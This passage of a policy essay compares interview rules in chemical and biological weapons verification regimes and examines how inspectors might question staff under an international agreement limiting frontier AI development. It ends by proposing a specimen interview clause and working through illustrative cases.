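By the second week of August it was clear that the other countries would not finish a protocol without the United States. Rissanen (2001), in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*, uses the phrase "do a Kyoto" for going ahead without it, after the climate treaty that other countries were pursuing despite American opposition. A protocol without the United States would have left out the country with the largest declared biodefence programme, and perhaps its companies' laboratories. So the American decision ended the talks, though an agreement by the November deadline was doubtful anyway. If governments had settled the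 dispute over exports, they would probably have adopted the interview rules with few changes, because nobody was using the rules as a bargaining chip.

### From 2001 to the Working Group

For the next two decades BWC members discussed confidence-building and national laws but did not negotiate on verification. In 2011 Australia, Japan and New Zealand proposed a working group on compliance. A year later they joined Canada and Switzerland in asking, in a paper called "We need to talk about compliance", what counts as compliance and how a state can demonstrate it. VEREX had finished its work without a common definition of compliance or verification, and BWPP notes that members still lack one.

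The American position shifted in 2021, when Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told BWC members that they had been "treading water" and should explore new measures, including some to give more assurance of compliance. In December 2022 the treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, scientific cooperation, and help for states that suffer an attack. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

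The conference specified that the new group does not replace the Ad Hoc Group or change its mandate, so the 1994 mandate to negotiate a binding instrument still formally exists. Some governments presumably want to be able to return to it, but the Ad Hoc Group's interview rules have no special standing in the new talks.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair issued on 1 October, contains no verification system. Its main recommendation on verification is that members set up another group, open to all of them, to develop a system. The topics recommended for study include on-site and off-site methods, compulsory declarations, a possible new organisation, and "investigative measures able to rapidly and credibly look into allegations" of a breach. The recommendations do not mention interviews or inspectors' access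 to personnel.

The draft's omission of interviews probably does not reflect a decision against them, since it names hardly any methods and also leaves out sampling and the inspection of records. Interviews could still return, because the draft allows the new group to decide which "measures previously identified" deserve reconsideration, and VEREX's list included interviewing. The draft also encourages states to test verification measures with industry and report the results. A trial in which inspectors question real laboratory staff, some with officials present and some without, would produce evidence that neither VEREX nor the Ad Hoc Group had.

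Other sentences would favour the inspected state if negotiators drafted an interview clause. Under them, verification should be "without prejudice to" national security, intellectual property and economic interests, and investigations should carefully balance effectiveness against the protection of sensitive information. Negotiators could cite both to argue that officials should be able to refuse questions on grounds of secrecy.

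The chair's text advanced slowly, and the December 2025 session ended with about half of it agreed. In February 2026 there was clear consensus that the next Review Conference should set up the verification group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie. Participants disagreed about what the group might do.

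Delegations disagreed over whether the draft should refer to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase carried over from 2022. Some maintained that verification works only if it is binding, while others thought a binding core could have voluntary additions. If interviews with scientists were voluntary, inspectors would have to negotiate them with each government when they wanted them, as investigators under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism do now.

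Delegations also disagreed about which parts of the BWC to verify. The United States proposed Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation and trade in biological materials. Verifying Article X could mean asking licensing officials in exporting countries why they had refused shipments. In 2001, Western governments had resisted outside review of such decisions.

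The August session began badly but made progress. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations refused to confirm in public wording they had accepted in private. The United States again questioned the term "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. A small group led by the Netherlands then found a compromise using language from Article I, and by the last day members had agreed on almost all the points about what the verification group could discuss. The daily reports of both 2026 sessions record no proposal or dispute about interviews.

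By the end of the August session, delegations had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. This figure overstates how close they are, because all of the agreement is provisional and lapses if the document as a whole fails. The remaining disputes are also among the oldest, including trade restrictions, the role of consensus in future bodies, and the powers of members' annual meetings. Most delegations supported the general direction, but Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned at the last meeting that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

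As of early October 2026, the Working Group had adopted only procedural reports. Its final session is due from 7 to 11 December, followed by the annual meeting of members from 14 to 16 December, which will set the dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. If that conference creates the verification group on the terms of the October 2025 draft, the group will report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless members call a special conference sooner. The chair has asked members to find ways to put some decisions into effect in 2027 instead. The verification group would still have to write a new interview clause for biological inspections from the beginning.

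## Proposals for inspecting AI developers and what they say about interviews

No treaty limits AI development, so governments have never had to negotiate over who may question an AI company's staff. Since 2025 several groups of researchers have published proposals for how inspectors could check compliance with such a treaty. Most of the proposals include interviews, but they usually cover them in a sentence or a few paragraphs and devote far more space to monitoring computer chips.

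### Why counting chips is not enough

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and want governments to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people until someone can build it safely. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

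Improvements in algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²², and its developers would no longer need approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

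Algorithmic research is much harder to detect than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A chemical weapons programme may leave residue that an inspector can swab, but a new training method may leave only code and the memories of the people who wrote it. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so inspectors could in principle question many of them.

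The main text of the MIRI agreement lists interviews with researchers alongside intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes, with the stated aim of using non-invasive measures. It doesn't specify who else would attend an interview or whether a researcher could refuse to answer.

### Whom inspectors would question

Scher's 2026 paper examines 28 measures for verifying a research ban under the MIRI agreement. In one, inspectors would interview relevant officials and "high-risk" researchers, those whose expertise or current work makes them relatively likely to do important banned research. Because people can qualify through their expertise, whatever their workplace, this group could include an engineer who left an AI company last year. The CWC's general clause would not cover that engineer.

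Scher ranks interviews fourth among eight measures for finding covert projects, after whistleblowers and two forms of intelligence gathering. His separate list for organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors does not include interviews. For those organisations he prefers automated code review and full-time auditors, like the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The auditors would presumably talk to staff every day, but he does not describe what they could ask.

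Inspectors at a chemical plant mostly ask staff how they arrived at the declared figures, whereas Scher's inspectors would try to find out whether a researcher had done banned work since the ban took effect. He expects governments to make such work a crime, possibly punishable by prison, so a truthful answer could be a confession. He does not discuss consent or a right to silence. If researchers had a right to silence, innocent ones might also use it on a lawyer's advice, so inspectors would learn little from a refusal.

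In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify the widest range of possible interviewees. They list the people likely to know about each type of violation, including engineers, officials who ordered the violation, data centre builders and guards, chip suppliers, and finance and legal staff. A guard at a secret data centre may not know what its computers are doing but can still tell inspectors that it exists.

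They also count the people whom developers publicly credited with building some prominent models. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as maintenance staff.

A developer could also send the wrong people to be interviewed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check employees' publications and social media, test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require, and compare the number of staff with what is normal for such work. In Iraq, UNMOVIC could compare the government's list of weapons staff with an earlier one. Inspectors visiting an AI developer for the first time would have no earlier list, though published credits could partly replace one.

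### Private visits and government oversight

The proposals differ most over privacy. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors secure a building near the developer's offices and that the developer be required to send relevant employees there regularly for short visits. All visits would last the same time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of a visit. The arrangement is mainly for whistleblowers, but inspectors would also interview employees there.

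Under the draft biological weapons protocol, a witness who asked for a private interview could stand out by asking. If inspectors interviewed every employee privately, attending would not single anyone out. This might also take little time. If each of Llama 3's 529 contributors spent half an hour with inspectors, one interviewer could see them all in about seven working weeks. But some companies that supply AI developers have around 100,000 employees, and inspectors there could interview only a small selection.

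Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes that international inspectors interview AI staff in neutral settings, with guarantees of the staff's safety. It rates the idea as highly feasible within a year.

In a later paper, Scher comes closer to the CWC's approach and suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. He cites the CWC's interview right as a precedent but does not mention the accompanying rules on who attends and on objecting to irrelevant questions.

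The CWC gives the right to attend an interview to the inspected state, whatever the employee's nationality, but his wording could give it to the employee's country of origin. AI companies employ many foreigners, so a Chinese official might watch a Chinese engineer in California answer questions about an American company. The American government would probably object, and the engineer might too. "Oversee" could also mean listening to a recording afterwards, which would be less intimidating during the interview but would give the government a complete record of it.

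A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), calls for "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could question employees on site about their work, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. The commentary does not discuss who could listen or what would happen to an employee who said too much. Such informal conversations might produce franker answers than formal interviews, but employees may hesitate to accuse a manager in an open-plan office where others can overhear.

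### Protecting trade secrets without an official in the room

Governments defend the CWC's attendance rule partly as a protection for secrets, so any proposal for private interviews needs another way to protect those secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on a narrow set of questions and on what information inspectors may share with employees. Employees could disclose only a small amount of information. They could also tell their company afterwards if an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets.

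The employee would do part of the job that the CWC gives to the official. But a company entitled to ask whether an inspector behaved improperly can use the same conversation to ask what the employee told the inspector. Letting employees complain to a neutral office instead might help, but Baker and colleagues do not propose one.

The most generous protections are for whistleblowers, who report violations deliberately. Scher suggests asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family, similar to the Iraq mandate's provision for relatives. He also points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards can encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the report independently. None of these proposals makes clear whether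 an engineer who accidentally revealed a violation in a compulsory interview would qualify for the same help.

### Checking answers against code and computing records

Under the CWC, the state may end up answering questions for its employee. Baker and colleagues instead suggest that employees check their employer's statements.

The developer would first declare what it had used its chips for and load the relevant code and records onto a single computer. An employee would read the parts that concerned her own work. One representative from each side would supervise, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. Inspectors would take only a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm that she had seen the same declaration the developer gave them. They would then ask her whether it was accurate.

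Suppose a company declares that a data centre spent all of March running an existing chatbot for customers. An engineer who helped to train a new model there that month would see that the declaration was false. She could say so without describing the model or how it worked, so an honest company would risk little by letting its engineers read its declarations. A company that had lied would have to make sure that everyone who had worked there in March was prepared to lie too.

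Inspectors could also compare answers with physical measurements. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record chips' power use and sample the data passing between them, and trusted computers that would rerun parts of a declared training run to check whether the results match those claimed. Scher would let inspectors request meeting notes, code changes and records of computing work. He would also have them review the code for training runs on monitored chips, since an unfamiliar method could come from banned research.

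AI Frontiers' commentary goes furthest. It would give inspectors read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could question an engineer about a job while looking at its log, and such questions would be much harder to evade than questions about events a year earlier. The commentary argues that companies would lose little by this, because foreign governments can already steal most of their secrets. This argument is weak, because a government that suspects theft can still try to prevent it and is unlikely to stop trying just to reassure the government it suspects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford University and elsewhere, is more cautious. It warns that states might see even one human assessor reading their algorithms as a serious security problem, and recommends allowing this only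 sparingly.

| Proposal | Who else attends the interview | Help for people who speak | Records to check answers against | Precedent for questioning staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Nobody from the developer, except while the employee reads declarations | Anonymity, and possibly rewards or asylum for whistleblowers | The developer's declarations and measurements of its chips | American whistleblower programmes |
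| Harack and colleagues | Not specified | A safe place for whistleblowers to report, possibly in a third country | Monitoring of data centres | IAEA interviews of nuclear staff |
| Scher | Possibly the researcher's country of origin | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Code, company records and training runs | The CWC |
| AI Frontiers | Not specified | None | Messages, work logs, code and chip use | Nuclear plants and banks |

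None of these four proposals includes a draft interview clause. They don't specify, for example, what would happen if a company objected to a question or a researcher refused to answer one. Harack and colleagues cite a study of the failed biological weapons protocol, but they do so when discussing states' fear that openness will make them less secure, not interviews.

### Would anyone reveal a violation?

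Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would work in high-stakes agreements. An interview can expose a violation only if the person knows about it and wants to reveal it. A government could keep those who knew away from inspectors, choose loyal staff for secret work, or threaten people's families. An agreement could oblige staff to tell the truth, but inspectors would have no particular reason to believe them. States would also fear that a careless answer might give away military secrets, so Harack and colleagues expect them to reject any strong right to interview. They think interviews could work well in low-stakes agreements, where nobody would go to such lengths to cheat.

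By this reasoning, interviews would be least useful for an agreement like MIRI's. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to prepare its scientists for interviews. The refusals in Iraq support this view, at least for governments that can imprison people who talk.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because large AI projects need hundreds of people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person involved in a violation has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 95 per cent with 300 people and about 18 per cent with 20. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how few people a secret project would need, and on whether they would decide independently whether to talk, which they probably would not if they feared the same police. Baker and colleagues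 accept that a small, carefully vetted team might escape detection.

They also expect interviews to strengthen the technical checks, because tampering with chips or faking computing records takes specialists, who could tell inspectors about it. Harack and colleagues explain how two checks combine in general. A cheat with a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading the other has a 1 per cent chance of evading both, provided that the checks are independent. They would not be independent if a government falsified its computing logs and then coached its engineers to match them, and the second check would then add little.

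Reliable lie detectors would help, and Scher wants governments to sponsor research into them and use them as an extra layer of screening. He acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for this purpose, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. However, if a test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest people, screening 20,000 researchers would put about 1,000 innocent ones under suspicion. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

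Automation may reduce the value of interviews whatever rules governments adopt. Scher notes that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project would need only the computing power. Baker and colleagues reply that people would probably still run the organisations, build the data centres and oversee the systems. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating developer could remove that training, but inspectors could interview the person who removed it.

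### Promises, an accord and state law

Companies and governments have not adopted anything like these proposals so far. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators will presumably talk to the companies' researchers, but with the companies' permission. A voluntary pledge by itself gives them no right to question someone the company doesn't want them to interview.

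On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor could not use it to insist on interviewing an engineer who did not want to be interviewed.

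State law can bind companies that have made no voluntary commitments. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026. But a state can enforce its law only against companies within its jurisdiction. New York's officials cannot require a laboratory in Shenzhen to answer questions, and the act does not give Chinese inspectors the right to question anyone in New York.

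## The clauses compared, and what an AI agreement would keep or change

Negotiators drafting an interview clause for an AI agreement could work from six earlier texts. Two are in the CWC, two are in the draft BWC protocol, and the Security Council wrote the other two for Iraq and Syria. The table compares them on the eight questions that every interview rule has to settle. For the draft protocol, it uses the proposals of August 2000. "No rule" means a text has nothing specific to that kind of interview.

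| Question | CWC, paragraph 46 | CWC, Part XI | BWC draft, facilities | BWC draft, field | Iraq, resolution 1441 | Syria, resolution 2118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be interviewed? | Any facility personnel | Victims, eyewitnesses, medical staff and other contacts of victims | Relevant facility personnel | Witnesses, exposed people, officials, staff of institutions | Anyone the inspectors choose | Anyone the OPCW has grounds to think important |
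| Who else attends? | State representatives | No rule | State representatives, possibly a lawyer or senior manager | State representatives, unless the interviewee objects | Inspectors decide | No rule |
| Is consent needed? | No rule | No rule | Yes | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| What may inspectors ask? | What the inspection needs | No rule | What the mandate needs | What the mandate needs | Anything within their mandates | Anything within the OPCW's mandate |
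| Who may object, and why? | The state, for irrelevance | No rule | The state, for irrelevance, security or commercial secrets | The state or the interviewee, on the same grounds | No rule | No rule |
| What follows a refusal? | Written question to the state, optional note | No rule | Written question to the state, optional note | Written question to the state, optional note | Immediate report to the Security Council | OPCW council meets within 24 hours of a report |
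| Who interprets and keeps the record? | State interprets and may have copies | Interview records go into the report | No rule | Team interprets, or the state if asked | Inspectors choose the mode of interview | No rule |
| What protects the interviewee later? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing beyond privacy | Interviews abroad, travel for relatives | Nothing |

All six texts state what a government must allow, and none obliges an individual to answer. Each ties the questions to the inspectors' mandate, either directly or through general rules. None gives the interviewee a copy of the notes or a remedy if someone punishes her.

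The differences depend mostly on whose people the drafters expected inspectors to question. Governments writing rules for their own factories and laboratories kept the right to have their officials present at interviews and to object to questions. They gave up some of these protections for interviews with victims and witnesses. The Security Council, writing rules for one distrusted state at a time, allowed no objections. The negotiators of the biological protocol also had instructions to keep their measures "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The United States still rejected the protocol because it doubted that it would improve verification.

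The Iraq mandate was stronger than the others on more than privacy. Its full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), entitled inspectors to the names of everyone who worked or had worked on Iraq's weapons programmes. It asked other governments to suggest people to interview and the conditions for interviewing them. It forbade Iraq to threaten UN staff, but did not extend that protection to the Iraqis they questioned.

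Governments tried to stop the Syrian terms from becoming a model. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) reprints the OPCW decision annexed to the resolution, which includes a disclaimer that it "does not create any precedent for the future". The disclaimer covers only the OPCW decision, which deals with sites, while the access to individuals is in the Council's resolution. A government resisting a similar rule for its AI companies would quote the disclaimer anyway. Paragraph 46 is the only one of the six clauses that states have accepted for their own industry, so AI negotiators would probably start there.

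### Rules that could carry over

An agreement might limit automated AI research, in which AI systems plan, run and assess the experiments that lead to better AI. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The automated code review he prefers for declared developers might show that an AI system had rewritten a training program. It would be worse at showing who gave the system that task and why, or whether the developer has more chips elsewhere, so inspectors would have to ask people.

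Paragraph 46's wording, "shall have the right to interview", is worth copying in place of the draft protocol's weaker "may". But a firm right carries risks. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse verification for political repression, and a government could steer inspectors towards a researcher it already wanted to intimidate. The right is easier to accept if it binds only the state and leaves the individual free to refuse an interview.

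An AI agreement should also keep the rule that limits interview questions to the inspection mandate, since no government would let foreign inspectors question its engineers about anything they liked. But a mandate for a chemical plant names a site and a chemical, and automated research may have neither a fixed site nor a quantity to check. If inspectors came to examine one data centre's work, an official could reject a question about a second data centre as outside the mandate. An AI agreement could avoid this by listing a few subjects that every mandate includes, such as undeclared chips, the tasks that staff gave to AI systems, and orders to conceal either. Companies would object that inspectors could then use a visit to any site to search for violations elsewhere. They would be right, so the list would have to be short.

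The rule on recording refusals needs only a small change. Paragraph 46 says that the team "may" note them, and changing this to "shall" would remove any pressure on a team leader to leave one out. The team should also count the people who declined by their own choice. It should give this count only to the governing council, without names and with any reasons people gave, because a defence lawyer would object that counting refusals turns silence into evidence.

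An AI agreement also needs a faster response to refusals than the CWC provides, where a report can take 30 days to reach the Director-General. An AI system can keep running experiments during that time. The Syrian decision, which required the OPCW's council to meet within 24 hours of a report of delay or poor cooperation, is a better model. Meeting that quickly may escalate a misunderstanding that two officials could have settled by telephone, so the rule should apply to refusals by a government or company, but not to hesitation by engineers.

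### Staff who work elsewhere or have left

The term "facility personnel" is the part of paragraph 46 that would work worst for AI. The people who know the process at a chemical plant mostly work beside it, but inspectors at a data centre would find electricians, guards and technicians who replace faulty chips. The engineer who tells the AI systems what to work on may be in another country, work for a contractor, or have recently resigned.

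An AI clause should define interviewees by their work instead of their workplace, and include people who did that work within the past few years. It would be useful to add paragraph 29 of the field rules proposed by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which obliges a state to enable interviews with people outside the area under investigation. In an AI agreement, every member state would need this duty, because remote staff live in many countries. Inspectors would also need the right to the names of current and former staff, as in the Iraq mandate, because otherwise they could only ask to interview people they already knew of.

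It is hard to say where such a category ends. Scher cites estimates of the number of relevant researchers that range from thousands, counting only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Under a wide definition, foreign inspectors could question volunteers who once fixed a bug in an open-source program.

The list of names is a more serious worry, because a complete register of the people who know how to build the most advanced AI would be very valuable to any intelligence service or recruiter. A government might refuse the whole agreement over it. States could reduce the risk by giving inspectors a list of posts and dates, and revealing a name only when inspectors choose a post. Inspectors would then depend on a list they could not fully check, though published credits and payroll totals would expose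 a crude omission.

### When the employer also has something to hide

Paragraph 46 puts a government official in the room, and the BWC facility draft would have allowed a senior manager too. In automated AI research, either may have something to hide. A company could break the limits without telling its government, or a government could run a secret project with a company's engineers while the company's managers knew little. In either case, if both an official and a manager were present, at least one of them would have a reason to punish the interviewee, and she might not know which.

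Interviews under an AI agreement should therefore be private unless the interviewee asks for someone else to be present, so that nobody attracts attention by requesting privacy. Neither the state nor the employer should choose that person. Some states would have to change their laws to allow this. The Indian law that NACWC quotes in its manual, for example, turns the state's right to attend into an officer's duty. The August 2000 drafts included a proposal, still in brackets, that each state make its laws compatible with the protocol. An AI agreement would need a similar rule.

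Governments have a good argument against private interviews, since inspectors can spy. Someone who can ask a sensible question about training an AI model has probably worked in the field, perhaps for a rival. The CWC already lets the Director-General add outside experts from a list after giving states 30 days to reject names (Part XI, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). But a state that accepted an expert and was then kept out of the interview would not know whether the expert had used it to check compliance or to collect methods.

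The evidence that inspections can protect secrets comes from escorted inspections. In *BWC Protocol*, Mahley (2000) told a congressional committee that the United States had not lost any sensitive information through CWC inspections. Susan Koch of the Defense Department told the same hearing that about 215 inspectors had taken part in work at the department's sites, including more than 270 visits and inspections, with no known disclosure. That is a good record, but American officials were present throughout, so it supports keeping them present at least as well as it supports trusting inspectors on their own.

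A sealed recording could meet part of the objection. The draft protocol dealt with a similar problem over samples. The August text, like the BWC Ad Hoc Group's rolling text of February 2000, would have given the investigators and the state sealed duplicate samples, which they could open only in each other's presence if a result needed clarification. A neutral office could hold a sealed recording of each interview and listen to it only after a complaint. An inspector would know that someone might later hear her questions, but the interviewee would know this too and may not trust strangers to keep the recording sealed. Some people would refuse to talk on those terms.

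An AI agreement would have to change the rules on interpreters as well as those on who attends, since an interview through a government interpreter isn't private. Inspectors should bring their own interpreters, though they will struggle to find ones who know the technical vocabulary. Translation software is an alternative, but it could come from one of the companies under inspection.

### Consent and silence

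An AI agreement should require the interviewee's consent, as the draft protocol does, because a truthful answer may incriminate the person who gives it. Inspectors should ask for consent themselves, in private, so that a company cannot claim that staff refused interviews they were never offered.

Guilty people will decline voluntary interviews. Compulsion would not help much, since a person forced to attend can still claim to remember nothing. Inspectors would have to rely on people who want to talk. Scher and colleagues suggest one reason they might: people involved in a secret project may fear what it could produce. Chemists under the CWC rarely had that reason to speak about their employer's work, though it is unclear how many AI researchers would act on it.

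### Trade secrets that may be violations

The BWC facility draft lets a state object to a question on commercial grounds. Copying that rule into an AI agreement would defeat the agreement's purpose. Suppose AI systems in a company's data centre discover a much cheaper way to train models, and the discovery is both the company's most valuable secret and proof that it broke the agreement. An official could truthfully object that an inspector's question touched on commercial data, and the clause would protect the evidence the inspectors came to find.

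Paragraph 46 lets a state object to a question only on grounds of relevance. This is safer but insufficient, because nobody at the site can overrule a state that calls a relevant question irrelevant, so someone independent has to decide. For international search warrants, Scher suggests approval by an international judge appointed with the host country's consent, and a similar referee could settle disputes over questions. An engineer could also explain a secret method to the referee alone, who would tell the inspectors only whether the agreement permitted that kind of work. The referee could ask the engineer follow-up questions, which a fixed list of questions would not allow.

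Companies with lawful secrets would still have reason to complain. In the 2000 testimony, Mahley described commercial secrets in chemical inspections as relatively localised and manageable, and warned that protecting them in biology could be much more complicated. AI is probably closer to biology, because the secret is often an idea that fits in a sentence. Even a rival that learned only which problem a company's AI systems were working on would know where to look. Using a referee would mean only one person hears the idea, but the two governments would have to agree on who that is, and candidates who understand the work and have no tie to either side may be rare.

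### Answers from the state

When a state objects under paragraph 46, it ends up answering the question itself, in writing and without a deadline. This procedure suits a chemical plant, where an official can look up a production figure. A government is unlikely to know what task an engineer gave to an AI system, so it would ask the company, and the company's lawyers would write the reply.

The state's duty to supply information is still worth keeping, because other states can hold a government responsible for a false answer. The written reply should supplement the interview and be due within a few days, and the people who know the facts should sign it. In a related measure in Scher's paper, several employees from different divisions would regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. The measure is modeled on the American law that requires chief executives to certify their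 company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher concedes that a highly competent cheat would defeat it. Inspectors would at least learn from the signatures whom to interview next, but signing would also put junior staff at legal risk for statements a lawyer had drafted.

### Protection from reprisal

Under Part II of the CWC's annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors who have left the country keep their immunity for what they did there in their official role. The people they questioned have no equivalent protection. An engineer at an AI company who spoke to inspectors could lose her job and her shares, be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or have to leave the country if her visa depends on her employer.

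An agreement could require states to forbid reprisals against interviewees, and to make any employer that dismisses one within a year of the interview show that it had another reason. Inspectors would contact the interviewee again after some months. The mandate would have to authorise this follow-up expressly, or the state could call it interference in its internal affairs. A government could also promise not to use an interviewee's answers against her in court. Prosecutors would dislike that, since a manager who had ordered the violation might volunteer for an interview to protect himself. But inspectors choose whom to invite, which limits this risk, and prosecutors could still use other evidence.

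None of this would help much against a government that was itself cheating, as the refusals in Iraq suggest. Of the six texts, only the Iraq mandate addressed that danger, by providing for interviews abroad. Asylum would be the closest equivalent, but states may object to it. Scher and colleagues note that some may see payments to whistleblowers as paying citizens to defect, and they could make the same complaint about asylum. Negotiators might do better to leave asylum to individual governments and put only employment and legal protection in the clause.

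### A specimen clause

The following wording puts these choices together. The periods of time are placeholders.

1. Inspectors shall have the right to interview in private any person who directs, carries out or supports AI research for a declared developer, or who did so in the past three years, wherever that person lives or works.
2. Each State Party shall give inspectors a list of the posts concerned, name the holder of any post they select, and enable interviews on its territory. Inspectors shall invite each person directly.
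3. A person may decline an interview or a question, and may bring a companion of his or her own choice. No other representative of a State Party or employer shall attend or listen.
4. Inspectors shall ask only what their mandate requires. Every mandate shall cover undeclared computing, the tasks that people gave to AI systems, and orders to conceal either.
5. No State Party or employer may forbid an answer. A person whose answer would disclose a trade secret may give it to the Referee, who shall tell inspectors only whether this Agreement permits the work.
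6. Inspectors shall provide interpretation and shall seal a recording of the interview. Only the Referee may open it, and only to decide a complaint.
7. Inspectors shall report any obstruction by a State Party or employer to the Council within 24 hours. They shall also report how many people declined, without names.
8. No State Party or employer shall punish a person for an interview or use the person's answers against him or her in court. Inspectors shall contact each person again within a year.

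The companion in the third paragraph is a weak point because a company can offer every employee a free lawyer, and most people would accept. The employer's lawyer would then hear the answers. Banning company lawyers would leave many engineers with no advice at all, so the agreement might have to include funding for independent ones.

The clause also covers only people who work for declared developers. Inspectors looking for an undeclared project would need another basis for questioning people, such as the challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

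### One engineer under two clauses

Suppose a developer declares that its AI systems only maintained customers' software during March. Power records from the data centre show nine nights at full load, although maintenance normally uses about a third of the chips. The log for those nights lists the tasks only by number, with the initials of the engineer who set them. She worked from home in a neighbouring country and resigned in April, two months before inspectors arrive.

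If the agreement had copied paragraph 46, inspectors could not interview her, because she no longer works for the company and never worked at the data centre. The state instead offers an interview with the site manager, who knows about cooling and electricity. An inspector asks him what the AI systems were doing on the nine nights. The official beside him objects that customers' work is not relevant to the inspection. The team leader explains why it is and submits the question in writing. Some weeks later the state replies that the developer was testing its maintenance tools at scale.

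This may be true. Paragraph 47 lets the inspectors judge which documents are relevant, so they can ask for the records behind the numbered tasks, and those records might settle the matter without the engineer. If the company has kept only brief task descriptions, the team reports an unresolved question and the Director-General asks the state to clarify it. The government has at least committed itself in writing, and no secrets have been disclosed.

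Under the specimen clause, the inspectors select the post behind the initials and the state supplies her name. The country where she lives enables the interview, and the inspectors write to her directly. She agrees and meets them in a hotel with a lawyer she has chosen. They ask what she told the AI systems to do. She says the answer is a trade secret and explains it to the referee instead, who reports that the agreement does not permit the work. Her manager had asked her to log it as maintenance, and she tells the inspectors this herself because it involves no secret. The inspectors now know to ask for the code the systems wrote on those nights.

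She might equally have said that it was a load test, which would ease the suspicion, or thrown the letter away, which would leave the team with one refusal and no new facts. She might also have resigned after a quarrel with the same manager, so the inspectors should not accuse anyone on her word alone, and the company can fairly ask to hear the accusation and answer it. But only one person set those tasks, so the company will know who spoke as soon as inspectors raise the point. Interviewing a dozen others first would make her a little harder to identify. The specimen clause gets the inspectors to the right witness much faster than paragraph 46 does, but it also exposes her more.

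### How much ten interviews could reveal

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has broken the agreement and inspectors interview ten people who work for it. If each interview has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the violation, regardless of what happens in the others, the chance that all ten reveal nothing is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one reveals the violation is therefore about 40 per cent. If each interview has a 30 per cent chance, that rises to about 97 per cent.

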